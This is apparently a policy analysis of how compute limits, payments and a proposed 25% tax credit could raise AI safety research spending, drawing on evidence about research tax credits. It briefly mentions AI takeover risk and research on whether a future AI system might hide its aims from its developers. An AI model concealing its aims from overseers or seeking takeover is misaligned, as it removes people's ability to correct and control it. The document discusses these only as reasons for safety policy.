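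These numbers are rough, as ptd admits, and the share of a reactor's cost that goes to safety is weak evidence of how much compute AI safety needs. The more modest argument is that a specific commitment, even if too small, would set a precedent for stronger ones.

Requiring developers to give safety research a minimum share of their compute may not slow capability research. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled within a year to $5.56 billion by mid-2026, which means it doubled about every six months. A developer might have 100 units of research compute and use 6 of them for safety. If its total doubles to 200 and it has to give safety 25%, safety research gets 50 units and capability research still grows from 94 to 150.

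Dean and Larsen would instead limit capability research to 15–20% of all compute. In their example, capability research's share falls from 64% to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research that doesn't advance capability rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They expect this won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

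Both kinds of rule need someone to check how developers use their chips. Lifland (2026), also at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that without such checks, a developer could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden research on unmonitored compute. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers record every job they run, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks and let an outside auditor verify it. Developers would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects they had classified as not advancing capability.

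Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. That may be accurate enough to enforce a 20% limit on capability research, but it would be a poor basis for paying developers by the safety compute they report, since safety research takes only 4% of compute in their starting example. Classification matters in Gan's model too. If safety research also advances capability and the regulator doesn't know it, the chance of catastrophe can be almost six percentage points higher than under the best fixed policy for a regulator who knows.

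### Paying developers to move compute

Incentives could achieve some of what these rules are meant to achieve. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggest that the government define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks and, if AI crosses one, encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. Companies could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster.

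Payments would have to be large to get developers to move compute from capability research to safety. At its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, a tenth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $2.2 billion a year. Even that may not be enough to persuade it to move a tenth of its compute. Anthropic said in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it could supply, yet it keeps a large amount for research. Gan infers that Anthropic values this research more than the revenue the same chips would earn from customers.

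Encouraging developers to move compute from capability research to serving customers would cost a government less than encouraging them to move it to safety research. Customers pay for the service, so the government only has to cover the difference between that revenue and what the capability research was worth to the developer. Safety research brings in little or no revenue to offset the loss. A general payment for giving up capability research would probably lead developers to use more compute for customers and add little safety research, unless the government paid more for safety research.

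Persuading all the leading developers to slow down at once would also be cheaper than persuading them one at a time. Part of the value of capability research is staying ahead of rivals, and in the model of Jensen and colleagues, only relative performance decides who wins. If every developer reduces its performance by the same proportion, nobody's chance of winning changes. But a developer that stays out while the others slow down gains ground, so a government might have to pay much more to the last developer to join than to the first.

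## Would a tax credit for safety research raise safety spending?

A 25% tax credit would probably raise the amount that developers report spending on safety research. Studies of ordinary research credits suggest an increase of about 40 cents to $2 for each dollar of tax revenue the government gives up. New research might account for only half of that increase, because developers would relabel some existing work and pay some researchers more for the same job. The credit's rules matter as much as its rate; for instance, one condition in the best-known US proposal could cost a developer millions of dollars if it increased its safety research for a single year.

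### What the existing credit covers

US developers can already claim the ordinary research credit for much of their safety research. The Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* requires a company to use a process of experimentation to discover technological information, with the aim of creating a new product, process or piece of software or improving the function, performance, reliability or quality of an existing one. Work to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers and work to make it better at mathematics both fit this description, and they earn the credit at the same rate.

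Some safety research fits the definition less well. The code excludes social science, so a study of why people trust chatbots too much might not qualify. It also excludes routine quality testing and research on products already in commercial production, which could rule out some tests of released models. Research into the dangers of systems that nobody has built yet may have no product to improve. The definition therefore probably favours work with a commercial use.

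Wages made up 70% of the research spending that companies claimed in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). If an employee spends nearly all of the year on qualifying research, their whole salary counts.

The rules on compute are harder to apply. A developer can't claim for chips it owns, but the tax code lets it claim for "the right to use computers" that belong to someone else. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that regulations from 1989 add three conditions: another company must own and operate the computer, the computer must be off the developer's premises, and the developer must not be its primary user.

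These conditions made sense for mainframes that many customers shared. A start-up that rents a few hours on a cloud provider's machines may meet all three, though it could struggle to prove that it wasn't the primary user of a particular server. A frontier developer that leases an entire data centre for several years would probably fail the third. For the largest developers, the credit therefore mainly subsidises salaries.

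### What an extra dollar earns

The credit has two versions, with headline rates of 20% and 14%, but an extra dollar of research earns only about 10 cents in one and 8 cents in the other. The base for the 20% version is a percentage of the company's average revenue over the previous four years. For most companies, that percentage depends on how much of their revenue they spent on research in earlier years. CRS estimates that 98% of corporations are at the minimum base, so this formula rarely matters.

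Under the 14% version of the credit, an extra dollar of spending earns the developer 14 cents now. It also raises the base, which is half of average spending over the previous three years, by about 17 cents in each of the next three years, and this reduces the credit by 2.3 cents each year. At the 6.82% interest rate that CRS uses, those reductions are worth 6.1 cents today, so the developer's net gain is 7.9 cents.

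Fast-growing developers can look better subsidised than they are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How the “Tax Cuts and Jobs Act” Changed Cost Recovery*, the 14% version of the credit applies to more than half of a growing company's research spending. If a developer doubles its research spending every year, the credit pays for about 12% of the total, but an extra dollar of research still earns only 7.9 cents in credit.

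The 2025 tax law reduced the credit's value again. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains that a company must now either subtract the credit from its research deduction or accept a credit that is 21% smaller. Either way, it keeps 79% of the credit's value. At the average marginal rate of 8.2%, the credit is then worth about 6.5 cents per dollar of research spending. But the deduction already lowers the after-tax cost of each dollar to 79 cents, so the credit still cuts the developer's after-tax cost by 8.2%.

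Suppose a developer has $1 billion of qualifying research, and 6% of it is safety research. An 8.2% credit on all of it would pay about $77 million for the other research and $5 million for safety. Adding a 25% credit for safety research would raise the safety credit to about $20 million, still only about a quarter of the credit for the other research.

### The proposal for a 25% credit

ARI designed its 25% incentive to add to the ordinary research credit. Axios reported that ARI began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the measure in that year's budget package, and noted that Republicans would probably accept financial incentives more readily than new rules. The package became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which lowered the cost of both safety and capability research but didn't create a safety credit.

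To claim ARI's credit, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where necessary, and maintain a published policy on how it assesses and handles dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years, which ARI says would give companies time to plan and would prompt Congress to review the results.

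The public policy would require little extra work from the leading companies. Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the proposal, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one. Publishing the research could be more expensive. A developer would receive $2.5 million for a $10 million project, but if it expects to gain $3 million by keeping the results secret, it will do better without the credit. The publication requirement would therefore discourage developers from claiming the credit for the research that rivals would find most useful, unless the redaction rules let developers withhold the valuable parts.

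The list of qualifying research is broad, covering AI alignment and protection against attacks but also data privacy, fairness and how people and AI systems work together. A developer could claim the credit for improving how its coding assistant asks programmers for feedback, which it already has strong commercial reasons to do. Spending could therefore rise by the full amount ARI hopes for without much more work on severe risks.

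Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25% rate gives $10 million, which Haykel deducts from Matrix's taxable income. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, that saves Matrix $2.1 million, or just over 5% of what it spent on the research. A true 25% credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

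ARI's shorter memo simply calls the measure a 25% credit, and Haykel presents exempt income as one way to apply it, so the final version could have been the more generous one. Haykel also suggests the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for loss-making developers. A developer with no tax bill could sell a transferable credit to a profitable company, probably at a discount.

CRS calculates that, for companies to do as much research as society would want, the credit would have to be 14% if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company, and 21% if it is worth four times as much. By the same formula, a 25% credit would be right if safety research were worth about nine times as much to society as to the developer. Nobody has measured this ratio, and CRS warns that there is little evidence to guide governments that want to favour particular kinds of research.

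### The trouble with last year's spending

ARI requires developers to spend more than they did the previous year so that the credit pays for new research. In the Matrix example, though, a developer that meets this condition earns the credit on all of its qualifying research, including what it was already doing. This creates a notch, a threshold where one more dollar of spending triggers the entire credit. If Matrix had spent $40 million the year before, it would get nothing for spending the same amount again, but one more dollar would earn it a $10 million credit.

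A notch, which pays the credit only once spending reaches a threshold, can produce real increases in safety spending. If Matrix had planned to spend $35 million and the threshold were $40 million, it would gain by spending another $5 million to collect the $10 million credit, even if the extra research were of no use to it.

However, any increase raises the amount the developer has to beat the next year. Suppose Matrix spends $41 million for one year and then returns to $40 million. It earns an extra $250,000 in credit in the first year but loses its entire credit in the second. At a 7% interest rate, the extra $1 million of research has cost it about $9.1 million in lost credits, on top of the research itself.

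The table compares four credit designs for two developers. One has a steady budget of $40 million, which it raises by just enough to qualify, and the other has a budget that grows by $5 million a year.

| Design of the 25% incentive | One-off extra $1 million, steady budget | One-off extra $1 million, growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on all safety research | gains $250,000 | gains $250,000 |
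| Tax exemption for income equal to 25% of the research | gains $52,500 | gains $52,500 |
| Credit only on the increase over last year | gains $250,000 | gains about $16,000 |
| Credit on all safety research if it exceeds last year's | loses about $9.1 million | gains $250,000 |

ARI's condition hardly affects a developer whose safety budget is growing quickly. Such a developer would qualify every year and collect 25% of its safety spending, including what it would have spent anyway. The condition matters more when growth stops or when a developer responds to an emergency. If a company moved a hundred people to safety work for six months after an incident, it could lose the next year's credit by moving them back. Some companies would keep them on safety work for that reason, but others might decide not to move them in the first place.

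The original research credit, which Congress passed in 1981, also had a rate of 25%, and it applied to research spending above a company's average for the previous three years. Critics objected that any increase in spending raised that average and so reduced later credits, and Congress changed the formula in 1989. A flat credit on all safety research would avoid this problem, but it would also pay for a lot of work that companies already do.

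### Paying customers and reclaiming credits

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a wider scheme that combines a credit for AI safety research with tax incentives for people who buy secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, adds tax surcharges on systems that pose risks to public safety. The final article was published in the *SMU Law Review* in 2026. No government appears to have adopted the scheme.

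The customer credit could matter more to a large developer than the research credit. Arbel's example is a 10% tax credit on the use of certified models. If it had applied to all of OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025, it would have been worth up to $1.3 billion to OpenAI and its customers. A 25% research credit on OpenAI's safety compute would have been worth about $75 million in 2024 if safety's share matched Anthropic's. The customer credit also rewards a developer for passing a safety test, so a developer couldn't qualify by relabelling its research.

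But the customer credit depends on a test that distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, and Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet. The credit also gives developers an advantage only over rivals that fail the test. Once every leading developer had passed, the government would be paying 10% of the cost of using AI, and some of that money would help finance more capable models.

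If a developer had received $300 million in credits over several years and would have to repay it after a serious failure, it would have a stronger reason to prevent one. However, this only works on companies that claim the credit, and the threat of repayment could deter a developer from claiming it if it thinks it might have an accident. Surcharges would also reach companies that never claimed the credit.

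Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, and that companies would lobby for weak standards or could move abroad. Narotzki says that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine the categories over time. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

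### How companies respond to ordinary research credits

No study measures how AI developers respond to a tax credit for safety research, so the best evidence comes from credits for research in general. Even the effect of those credits is hard to estimate. When a credit depends on a company's past and present spending, the company's own decisions change its marginal credit rate. A simple comparison of credit rates and research spending therefore can't separate the credit's effect on spending from the reverse effect.

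Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, avoided this problem by using US tax law changes between 1981 and 1991 that altered the credit by different amounts for different companies, for reasons other than their latest spending decisions. Using confidential tax returns, Rao found that a 10% fall in the cost of research led the average company to raise its ratio of research spending to sales by about 20%, an elasticity of about −2.

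In 2008 the UK raised the size limit for its more generous research tax relief from 250 to 500 employees. In *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (2019), Irem Guceri and Li Liu compared companies that became eligible with larger ones that didn't, before and after the change. They estimated an elasticity of about −1.6, which meant more than a pound of additional research for each pound of tax the government gave up.

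CRS lists other recent estimates, including Chang's of −2.8 to −3.8, which is based on differences between US states. Russell Thomson estimates an elasticity of only −0.5 in the short run but around −4 in the long run, although he considers the long-run figure less certain. Hall found that the US credit of the 1980s worked, but that companies took several years to adjust fully. A safety credit might therefore have only a small effect in its first year or two, which is a long time in AI development.

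Developers could respond more strongly to a safety credit than these averages suggest. A company has to find new money and people to expand its research as a whole, but it can expand safety research by moving people from capability work. Rao's results offer some support, because companies responded mainly by increasing the kinds of research that qualified, although the same result would appear if they had become better at describing their research as qualifying.

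Developers might also move safety teams to the United States, because the US credit covers only research done there. This seems less likely, because in a survey of multinational companies that CRS cites, tax breaks ranked last of nine factors in decisions to put research abroad. Protection of intellectual property and the availability of researchers mattered most.

### Relabelled research and higher pay

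The best-known evidence of relabelling comes from China. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and his co-authors studied a programme that cut a company's income tax rate from 25% to 15% if it spent enough on research. The threshold ranged from 3% of sales for large companies to 6% for small ones. Many companies reported spending just over the threshold, and their other administrative expenses fell at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those expenses as research. Chen and his co-authors estimated that relabelling accounted for about a quarter of the research spending that companies reported.

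Research is much easier to distinguish from administration than safety work is from capability work, so relabelling could be worse under an AI safety credit. But there are only a few frontier developers, so tax officials could examine each one more closely than they could thousands of Chinese manufacturers.

The Chinese study also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. A likely reason is that a company gains nothing by relabelling more expenses once it has passed the threshold. ARI's design wouldn't have this advantage, because a developer above the threshold would still collect 25 cents for each extra dollar it relabelled.

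Even genuine spending may buy less research than it seems to, because some of the money may go to raising scientists' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending is pay and that the number of scientists can't grow quickly. He used wage data to show that increases in US government research funding raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of research policy could therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Goolsbee studied direct government spending, but CRS has a similar worry about the research credit because wages are such a large part of it.

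Safety researchers are in short supply. If a developer pays one $600,000, a 25% tax credit would let it raise the salary to $800,000 without increasing its own cost. If several developers compete for the same people, much of the credit could go to higher salaries. Universities and government institutes would have to match those offers without a credit, because they don't pay corporate tax. Some of the increase in developers' safety spending could then pay for researchers who used to do similar work elsewhere.

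This should be less of a problem over time, because many people who work on capability have the skills to work on safety. A higher salary could persuade some of them to switch, which would also slow capability research a little.

### What happened with orphan drugs

Arbel's main precedent, the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, is closer to a safety credit than the ordinary research credit is, because it favours one kind of research over others. It gave companies a credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials of drugs for rare diseases, mostly those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Congress halved the rate to 25% in 2017.

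Wesley Yin's *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008) compared trials for rare diseases before and after the Orphan Drug Act, which introduced a tax credit for such trials. New trials rose, and the increase lasted for the more common of these diseases but was smaller and more temporary for the rarest. The credit seems to have worked best where a drug was already close to being profitable.

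If safety research follows the same pattern, a credit would raise spending most on work that is almost profitable already, such as making a model more reliable or harder for criminals to misuse. It would raise spending less on research with little commercial value, such as studying whether a future system might hide its aims from its developer. The gap between the public's interest and the developer's is likely to be largest for this second kind of research.

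Some drug companies also divided a common disease into narrower conditions, each rare enough to qualify for orphan status, according to Yin's work. An AI developer could similarly split a large product project into parts and present one as robustness research. The drug companies had to convince the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug qualifies and has long experience of judging medical claims. No agency has a comparable role for AI safety research.

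Besides the tax credit, the 1983 Act gave the maker of an approved orphan drug seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease. That protection can be worth far more than a credit on the trials, so the growth in orphan drugs overstates what a tax credit could do by itself. ARI's proposal offers no such protection, and its publication rule would make it easier for rivals to copy the results.

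### What the government would get for its money

The table extends the earlier example of a developer with a $100 million safety budget and a flat 25% credit, again ignoring other taxes. The last column assumes that a quarter of the reported increase is relabelled work and that higher pay inflates the rest by 40%, the middle of Goolsbee's range.

| Elasticity | Reported increase | Tax revenue lost | Reported increase per $1 lost | New research per $1 lost |
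|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (Thomson, short run) | $12.5 million | $28.1 million | $0.44 | $0.24 |
| −1 (older studies) | $25 million | $31.3 million | $0.80 | $0.43 |
| −1.6 (Guceri and Liu) | $40 million | $35 million | $1.14 | $0.61 |
| −2 (Rao) | $50 million | $37.5 million | $1.33 | $0.71 |
| −4 (Thomson, long run) | $100 million | $50 million | $2.00 | $1.07 |

These figures are rough, and the assumed amount of relabelling may be too low. The Chinese estimate was a quarter of all reported research, not just of the increase. If a quarter of the developer's total were relabelled, the whole apparent increase at an elasticity of −1 would disappear.

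A return of 43 or 61 cents could still be good value if the research helped to prevent a disaster, but it should be compared with other uses of the same money. A dollar of grants for safety research buys close to a dollar of additional work if the researchers had no other funding, although grants can raise salaries too. CRS notes that, by some estimates, public research brings society a higher return than subsidised private research. But Haykel argues that the leading developers have the expertise and the best access to the most advanced systems, and some safety research is very hard to do without that access.

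### Can a credit compete with the rewards for capability?

A common objection is that no realistic credit could compete with the profits from a more powerful model. The hypothetical $75 million research credit for OpenAI would indeed be small, equal to about two days of its 2025 revenue.

But a developer doesn't always have to choose between safety and capability projects. In the first section's example, a 25% credit was enough to make a $10 million safety project worthwhile. The credit would still be enough if the developer also had a capability project expected to make a $1 billion profit, as long as it had the money and staff for both. In the 1980s, drug companies had far more lucrative products to work on, but the number of trials for rare diseases still rose.

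The objection is much stronger when the projects need the same scarce people or chips. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes this as the central trade-off in the AGI race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which developers can't use the same resources both to move faster and to make their systems safer. If the safety project would take the team away from the capability project, the developer would have to give up the $1 billion profit, and $2.5 million of tax relief won't change its decision.

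Developers are also short of time. ARI argues for a credit by citing reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors, and that a later internal analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed. A credit would have done little to prevent the rush. If two more weeks of testing cost $2 million in salaries and delay $40 million of revenue, a 25% credit on the salaries pays $500,000. Credits are better suited to research that can run alongside product development than to precautions that delay a release.

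A credit also doesn't reduce the reward for getting ahead, and it could leave a developer with more money for the race. At an elasticity of −1, the developer in the table increases its reported safety spending from $100 million to $125 million but gets $31.3 million back. Its own contribution falls to about $94 million, and it can spend the other $6 million on capability research. The developer puts more of its own money into safety only if the elasticity is stronger than about −1.3. The estimates by Rao and by Guceri and Liu are stronger than that, but those in the older studies and Thomson's short-run estimate are not.

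## How do firm size, complexity and salience change the response?

Small companies usually respond more strongly to tax incentives than large ones, especially when the incentive gives them cash immediately. A frontier developer with big losses and a lot of cash fits neither group, because it may wait years to use a tax credit and hardly needs the money. Complicated rules also weaken the response at small firms, and at large firms the people who allocate compute may never notice the credit. All the evidence on how firms respond to tax comes from outside AI. The only evidence on AI developers is their published finances and a few accounts of how they choose safety measures.

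### Small firms, or firms short of cash?

Eric Zwick and James Mahon's *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017) studied two periods, 2001–04 and 2008–10, when US firms could deduct much of the cost of new equipment early. It used data on more than 120,000 firms to compare industries that buy long-lived equipment, and so gain most from early deductions, with industries that buy short-lived equipment. The early deductions raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in the first period and 16.9% in the second, and small firms responded 95% more strongly than big ones.

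These are large responses to a discount of a few per cent, but they are weak evidence about purchases of AI chips. The averages give small and large manufacturers equal weight, while a few very large firms buy most of the chips. The discount is also smaller for servers than for most equipment because servers are short-lived.

Cash seems to explain much of the difference in how small and big firms respond. Zwick and Mahon found that firms responded strongly when the deduction cut their tax bill at once, and hardly at all when it would only cut a later one. Firms with little cash also responded more than firms with a lot. Discounting at normal interest rates would not explain the weak response to later tax cuts, because a tax cut that arrives in two or three years would still keep most of its value.

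Small firms often get better terms too, so it is hard to tell whether they respond more because they are small. The UK's 2008 reform helps separate the effect of size from the effect of better terms. Along with the employee limit, it raised the limit on a company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies under the limit could deduct an extra 75% of their research spending, compared with 30% for larger companies, and could claim cash if they made a loss. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors compared companies just below and just above the new asset limit. The two groups were almost the same size, so size could not explain any difference in their research.

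*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023) estimates an elasticity of about −4 and finds that the favoured companies also produced more patents. It suggests that the response was so strong because smaller companies find it harder to raise money. But Guceri and Liu estimated only −1.6 from the same reform, using a different group of companies and the employee limit, so the true figure for small firms is uncertain.

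Canada offers a more direct test of the effect of cash. It gives small private companies a research credit of 35%, compared with 20% for others at the time of the study, and pays it out to those that owe no tax. In 2004 the government let slightly more profitable companies qualify. Ajay Agrawal, Carlos Rosell and Timothy Simcoe report in *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (2020) that the newly eligible companies raised their research spending by 17%. The increase was larger among companies that owed no tax and so received the credit as a refund.

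The Canadian companies increased their spending on outside contractors more than their wage bills, probably because hiring is slow and a new employee is a lasting commitment. An AI start-up with a safety credit might similarly pay an outside firm to test its model before hiring its own safety team.

A firm with many employees can still do little research. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined company data from 20 members in its microBeRD project and found that an extra euro of tax support produced about €1.40 of research on average, and more at small firms. Small firms seemed to respond more mainly because they did less research to begin with. If so, a frontier developer that spends billions on research should increase that spending by only a small percentage, even though it is much younger than most large companies.

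But a strong response does not always make a subsidy good value. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, estimated in 2020 that each pound of tax relief generated at most £1.28 of research under its scheme for small and medium-sized companies, and at least £2.40 under its scheme for large companies. The two estimates may not be fully comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a government gets the most research by paying the smallest firms.

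### Big losses and a lot of cash

In the tax studies, firms that owe no tax are often short of money. Anthropic probably owes little tax, but Mint reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Together these came to about 93% of the money it had raised since its founding. Its stock market listing in November brought in more.

When Anthropic could use a tax credit depends on the losses it can set against future profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives operating losses totaling almost $12 billion from the start of 2024 to June 2026. The company's accumulated deficit, its total losses since it began, was $132.9 billion. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that $113.2 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments as Anthropic's valuation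 rose. A company can't normally deduct such changes from its taxable income.

This leaves about $19.7 billion. If Anthropic can eventually deduct between $12 billion and $20 billion, it will save roughly $2.5 billion to $4 billion in federal tax. This is an inference from its accounts, and the actual deductions could be quite different because tax and accounting rules treat research costs and employees' shares differently.

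Losses from earlier years would not necessarily stop Anthropic from using a credit once it made a taxable profit. Under US law, losses from after 2017 can cancel only 80% of a later year's taxable income. Suppose a developer makes a taxable profit of $5 billion and has plenty of these losses left. After deducting them, it would still have $1 billion of taxable income and owe $210 million in tax before credits. Credits could cancel about three-quarters of that tax, or $157 million, which is far more than a $10 million safety credit.

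The developer may already have unused ordinary research credits, though, and US rules make it use credits carried forward from earlier years before new ones. If it had $500 million of these, they would use up the $157 million annual allowance for more than three years, and the developer could not use the new safety credit until then. Legislators could avoid this delay by making the safety credit refundable or exempting it from the general limit.

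Deductions for employees' shares could delay the tax bill further. Technology companies often promise staff shares but hand them over only after a stock market listing. A company can then deduct the shares' market value from its taxable income. Citizens for Tax Justice, a US campaign group, calculated that Facebook made a US profit of $1.1 billion in 2012, the year it listed, and received a tax refund of $429 million, largely because of such deductions. Anthropic's deductions could be much bigger if it pays its staff in a similar way, since it is worth far more than Facebook was.

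Making a credit refundable would raise its value, but Anthropic is not short of cash for safety research. It may therefore not show the extra response that Agrawal and colleagues found among Canadian companies that received refunds.

OpenAI might value a refund more, because it depends on investors to cover its losses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, based on accounts that became public through the press rather than a stock market filing. A tax credit for those costs would be worth less to OpenAI than to Microsoft, which is profitable and could use it sooner. If Microsoft received the credit, OpenAI would depend on it to pass on the benefit through lower prices.

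Hyperscalers are very profitable but are running through their cash, the opposite of Anthropic's position. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If they have to borrow more, immediate tax relief becomes somewhat more valuable to them. But they can borrow far more cheaply than the small firms in Zwick and Mahon's data, so the effect is probably modest. Even at Anthropic, Epoch AI does not expect a lack of finance to be the immediate obstacle to buying more compute.

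Size also limits how quickly a developer can respond. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchases and lease payments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Mowshowitz, some of Anthropic's largest contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. A new tax break could influence only the contracts it has yet to sign.

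### Why firms leave money unclaimed

A firm can respond to an incentive only if it knows about it and thinks claiming it is worth the trouble. Many firms don't claim even when the government owes them cash. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (2021), Zwick looked at US companies that had made a loss after paying tax in earlier years. They could use the loss to get some of that tax back or to reduce later tax. In a sample of 1.2 million tax returns, only 37% of the companies eligible for a refund claimed one.

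Some companies may have had good reasons to wait, such as expecting a higher tax rate in future, but Zwick found that a simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain why so few claimed. He also followed companies that changed their tax preparer, including some that had to because the preparer had died or moved away, and found that small companies were more likely to claim when they had a sophisticated preparer.

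Claiming a research credit takes more work than claiming a refund for a loss, because a company has to show what each project was for and who worked on it. For tax years beginning in 2026, most companies must describe on the US claim form the products or software behind their largest research costs, with exemptions for small claimants. A safety credit would also require companies to say whether each project was about safety or capability.

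Suppose a developer pays 40 safety researchers $1 million each a year and can claim a 25% credit on their pay, worth $10 million. If each researcher spends an hour a week recording their work for the claim, the developer loses about one researcher's time, worth $1 million, or a tenth of the credit. The developer would probably still claim, but it might leave out people who divide their time between safety and product work, because their records would take the longest to prepare and would be the easiest for an auditor to dispute.

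Fixed costs matter much more for small claims. A start-up with one safety researcher paid $200,000 would receive a $50,000 credit. If it had to pay an adviser $20,000 to prepare the claim, it would keep only $30,000, and its founders might decide the claim wasn't worth their time. Companies are more likely to claim large incentives, which may be why almost every eligible company uses Virginia's data-centre exemption.

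Tax relief that is easy to claim is also open to error and fraud. HMRC estimated that these accounted for 16.7% of the UK's spending on research tax relief in 2020–21, or £1.13 billion. *HMRC's approach to Research and Development tax reliefs* (2023) put the share at 24.4% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies but under 4% in the scheme for large ones. Small companies were more likely to depend on outside advisers, some of whom sold their services aggressively and took a percentage of the money claimed.

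In August 2023, the UK began requiring companies to send a detailed description of their research with each claim. The number of claims for 2023–24 fell by about a quarter. HMRC presumably stopped some bad claims this way, but it may also have deterred honest companies that found the description too much work. The government had also cut the relief for small companies that April, so the new requirement alone may not explain the fall.

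The same trade-off would apply to AI safety, but frontier developers can handle the paperwork. A government could therefore ask them for full records, including logs of their compute use, while offering start-ups a short form and a low maximum credit, which would limit the loss from each bad claim.

### Who notices the credit?

People can also know about a tax and ignore it when they make a decision. Economists call the visibility of a tax its salience. Shops in the United States normally add sales tax at the till, but Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft persuaded a Californian supermarket to add tags showing the price with tax to about 750 products for three weeks. *Salience and Taxation* (2009) reports that sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% compared with similar products and other stores. Most shoppers in a survey knew that the products were taxable, so the tags probably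 worked by reminding them.

Company managers, like shoppers, respond to the figures they see, even when the company employs tax specialists, and some tax savings don't appear in those figures. Early deductions only postpone tax, and a company's published accounts record the later tax straight away, so its reported profit doesn't change. An investment tax credit, by contrast, permanently lowers the company's tax and raises its reported profit.

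*Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of Corporate Income Taxes* (Jesse Edgerton, 2012) found that investment tax credits had more effect on investment than early deductions of the same value. Credits raise reported profits, while early deductions only bring forward cash savings, so the finding suggests that managers care about reported profits as well as cash. A safety credit should therefore have more effect at a profitable company than a faster deduction that saves the same amount of money.

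A tax law can lower a company's tax payments while also reducing its reported profit. Meta told investors to expect lower tax payments under the 2025 law, but it also reported a one-off accounting charge of $15.93 billion because of the law. The charge reflected accumulated tax benefits that Meta no longer expected to use because of a minimum tax. Anyone looking only at reported profit would have thought that the law had cost Meta a large sum.

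A tax credit may not immediately improve a loss-making developer's cash flow or reported results. The developer has to wait for any cash, and accounting rules generally prevent a company with a long record of losses from counting an unused credit as an asset until the company is likely to use it.

Even managers who think about tax may use the wrong rate. *Tax Rates and Corporate Decision-making* (Graham, Hanlon, Shevlin and Shroff, 2017) reports a survey in which many tax executives said their companies evaluated new projects with the average tax rate from their published accounts instead of the rate on the next dollar of profit. Such a company could easily overlook a safety credit. A $10 million credit at a company with $100 billion in profit lowers its average tax rate by one hundredth of a percentage point. If managers apply this average to every project, the credit doesn't make the safety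 project look cheaper than any other.

At an AI developer, the tax department would claim the credit, but someone else would decide how to divide the compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic shares a single pool of compute across all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. The people who divide the compute have no reason to give safety more chips unless the company tells them about the credit or adds the money to the safety team's budget.

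Timing makes this worse, because a US company that does safety research in January 2027 will normally claim the credit in 2028, when it files its tax return. By then it will have reallocated its compute many times and may have released several new models. A finance director can plan for the credit in advance, but a research manager with a fixed 2027 budget can't spend money that arrives in 2028.

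The UK tried to solve this problem for large companies in 2013 by replacing an extra tax deduction with a credit that companies could include in their operating profit, above the tax line in their accounts. The Treasury wanted research managers to see the credit and count it in their budgets. HMRC's estimate of at least £2.40 of research per pound is for this scheme, which is consistent with visibility helping. This is only weak evidence, because the scheme also differed from the one for small companies in its rates and in the kinds of companies that used it.

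A government could make a safety incentive even more visible by giving compute directly to a named safety team. The team would know what it had received and could start using it immediately. But the developer could take back some of the team's ordinary compute, so the government would also need a rule about the team's existing compute budget.

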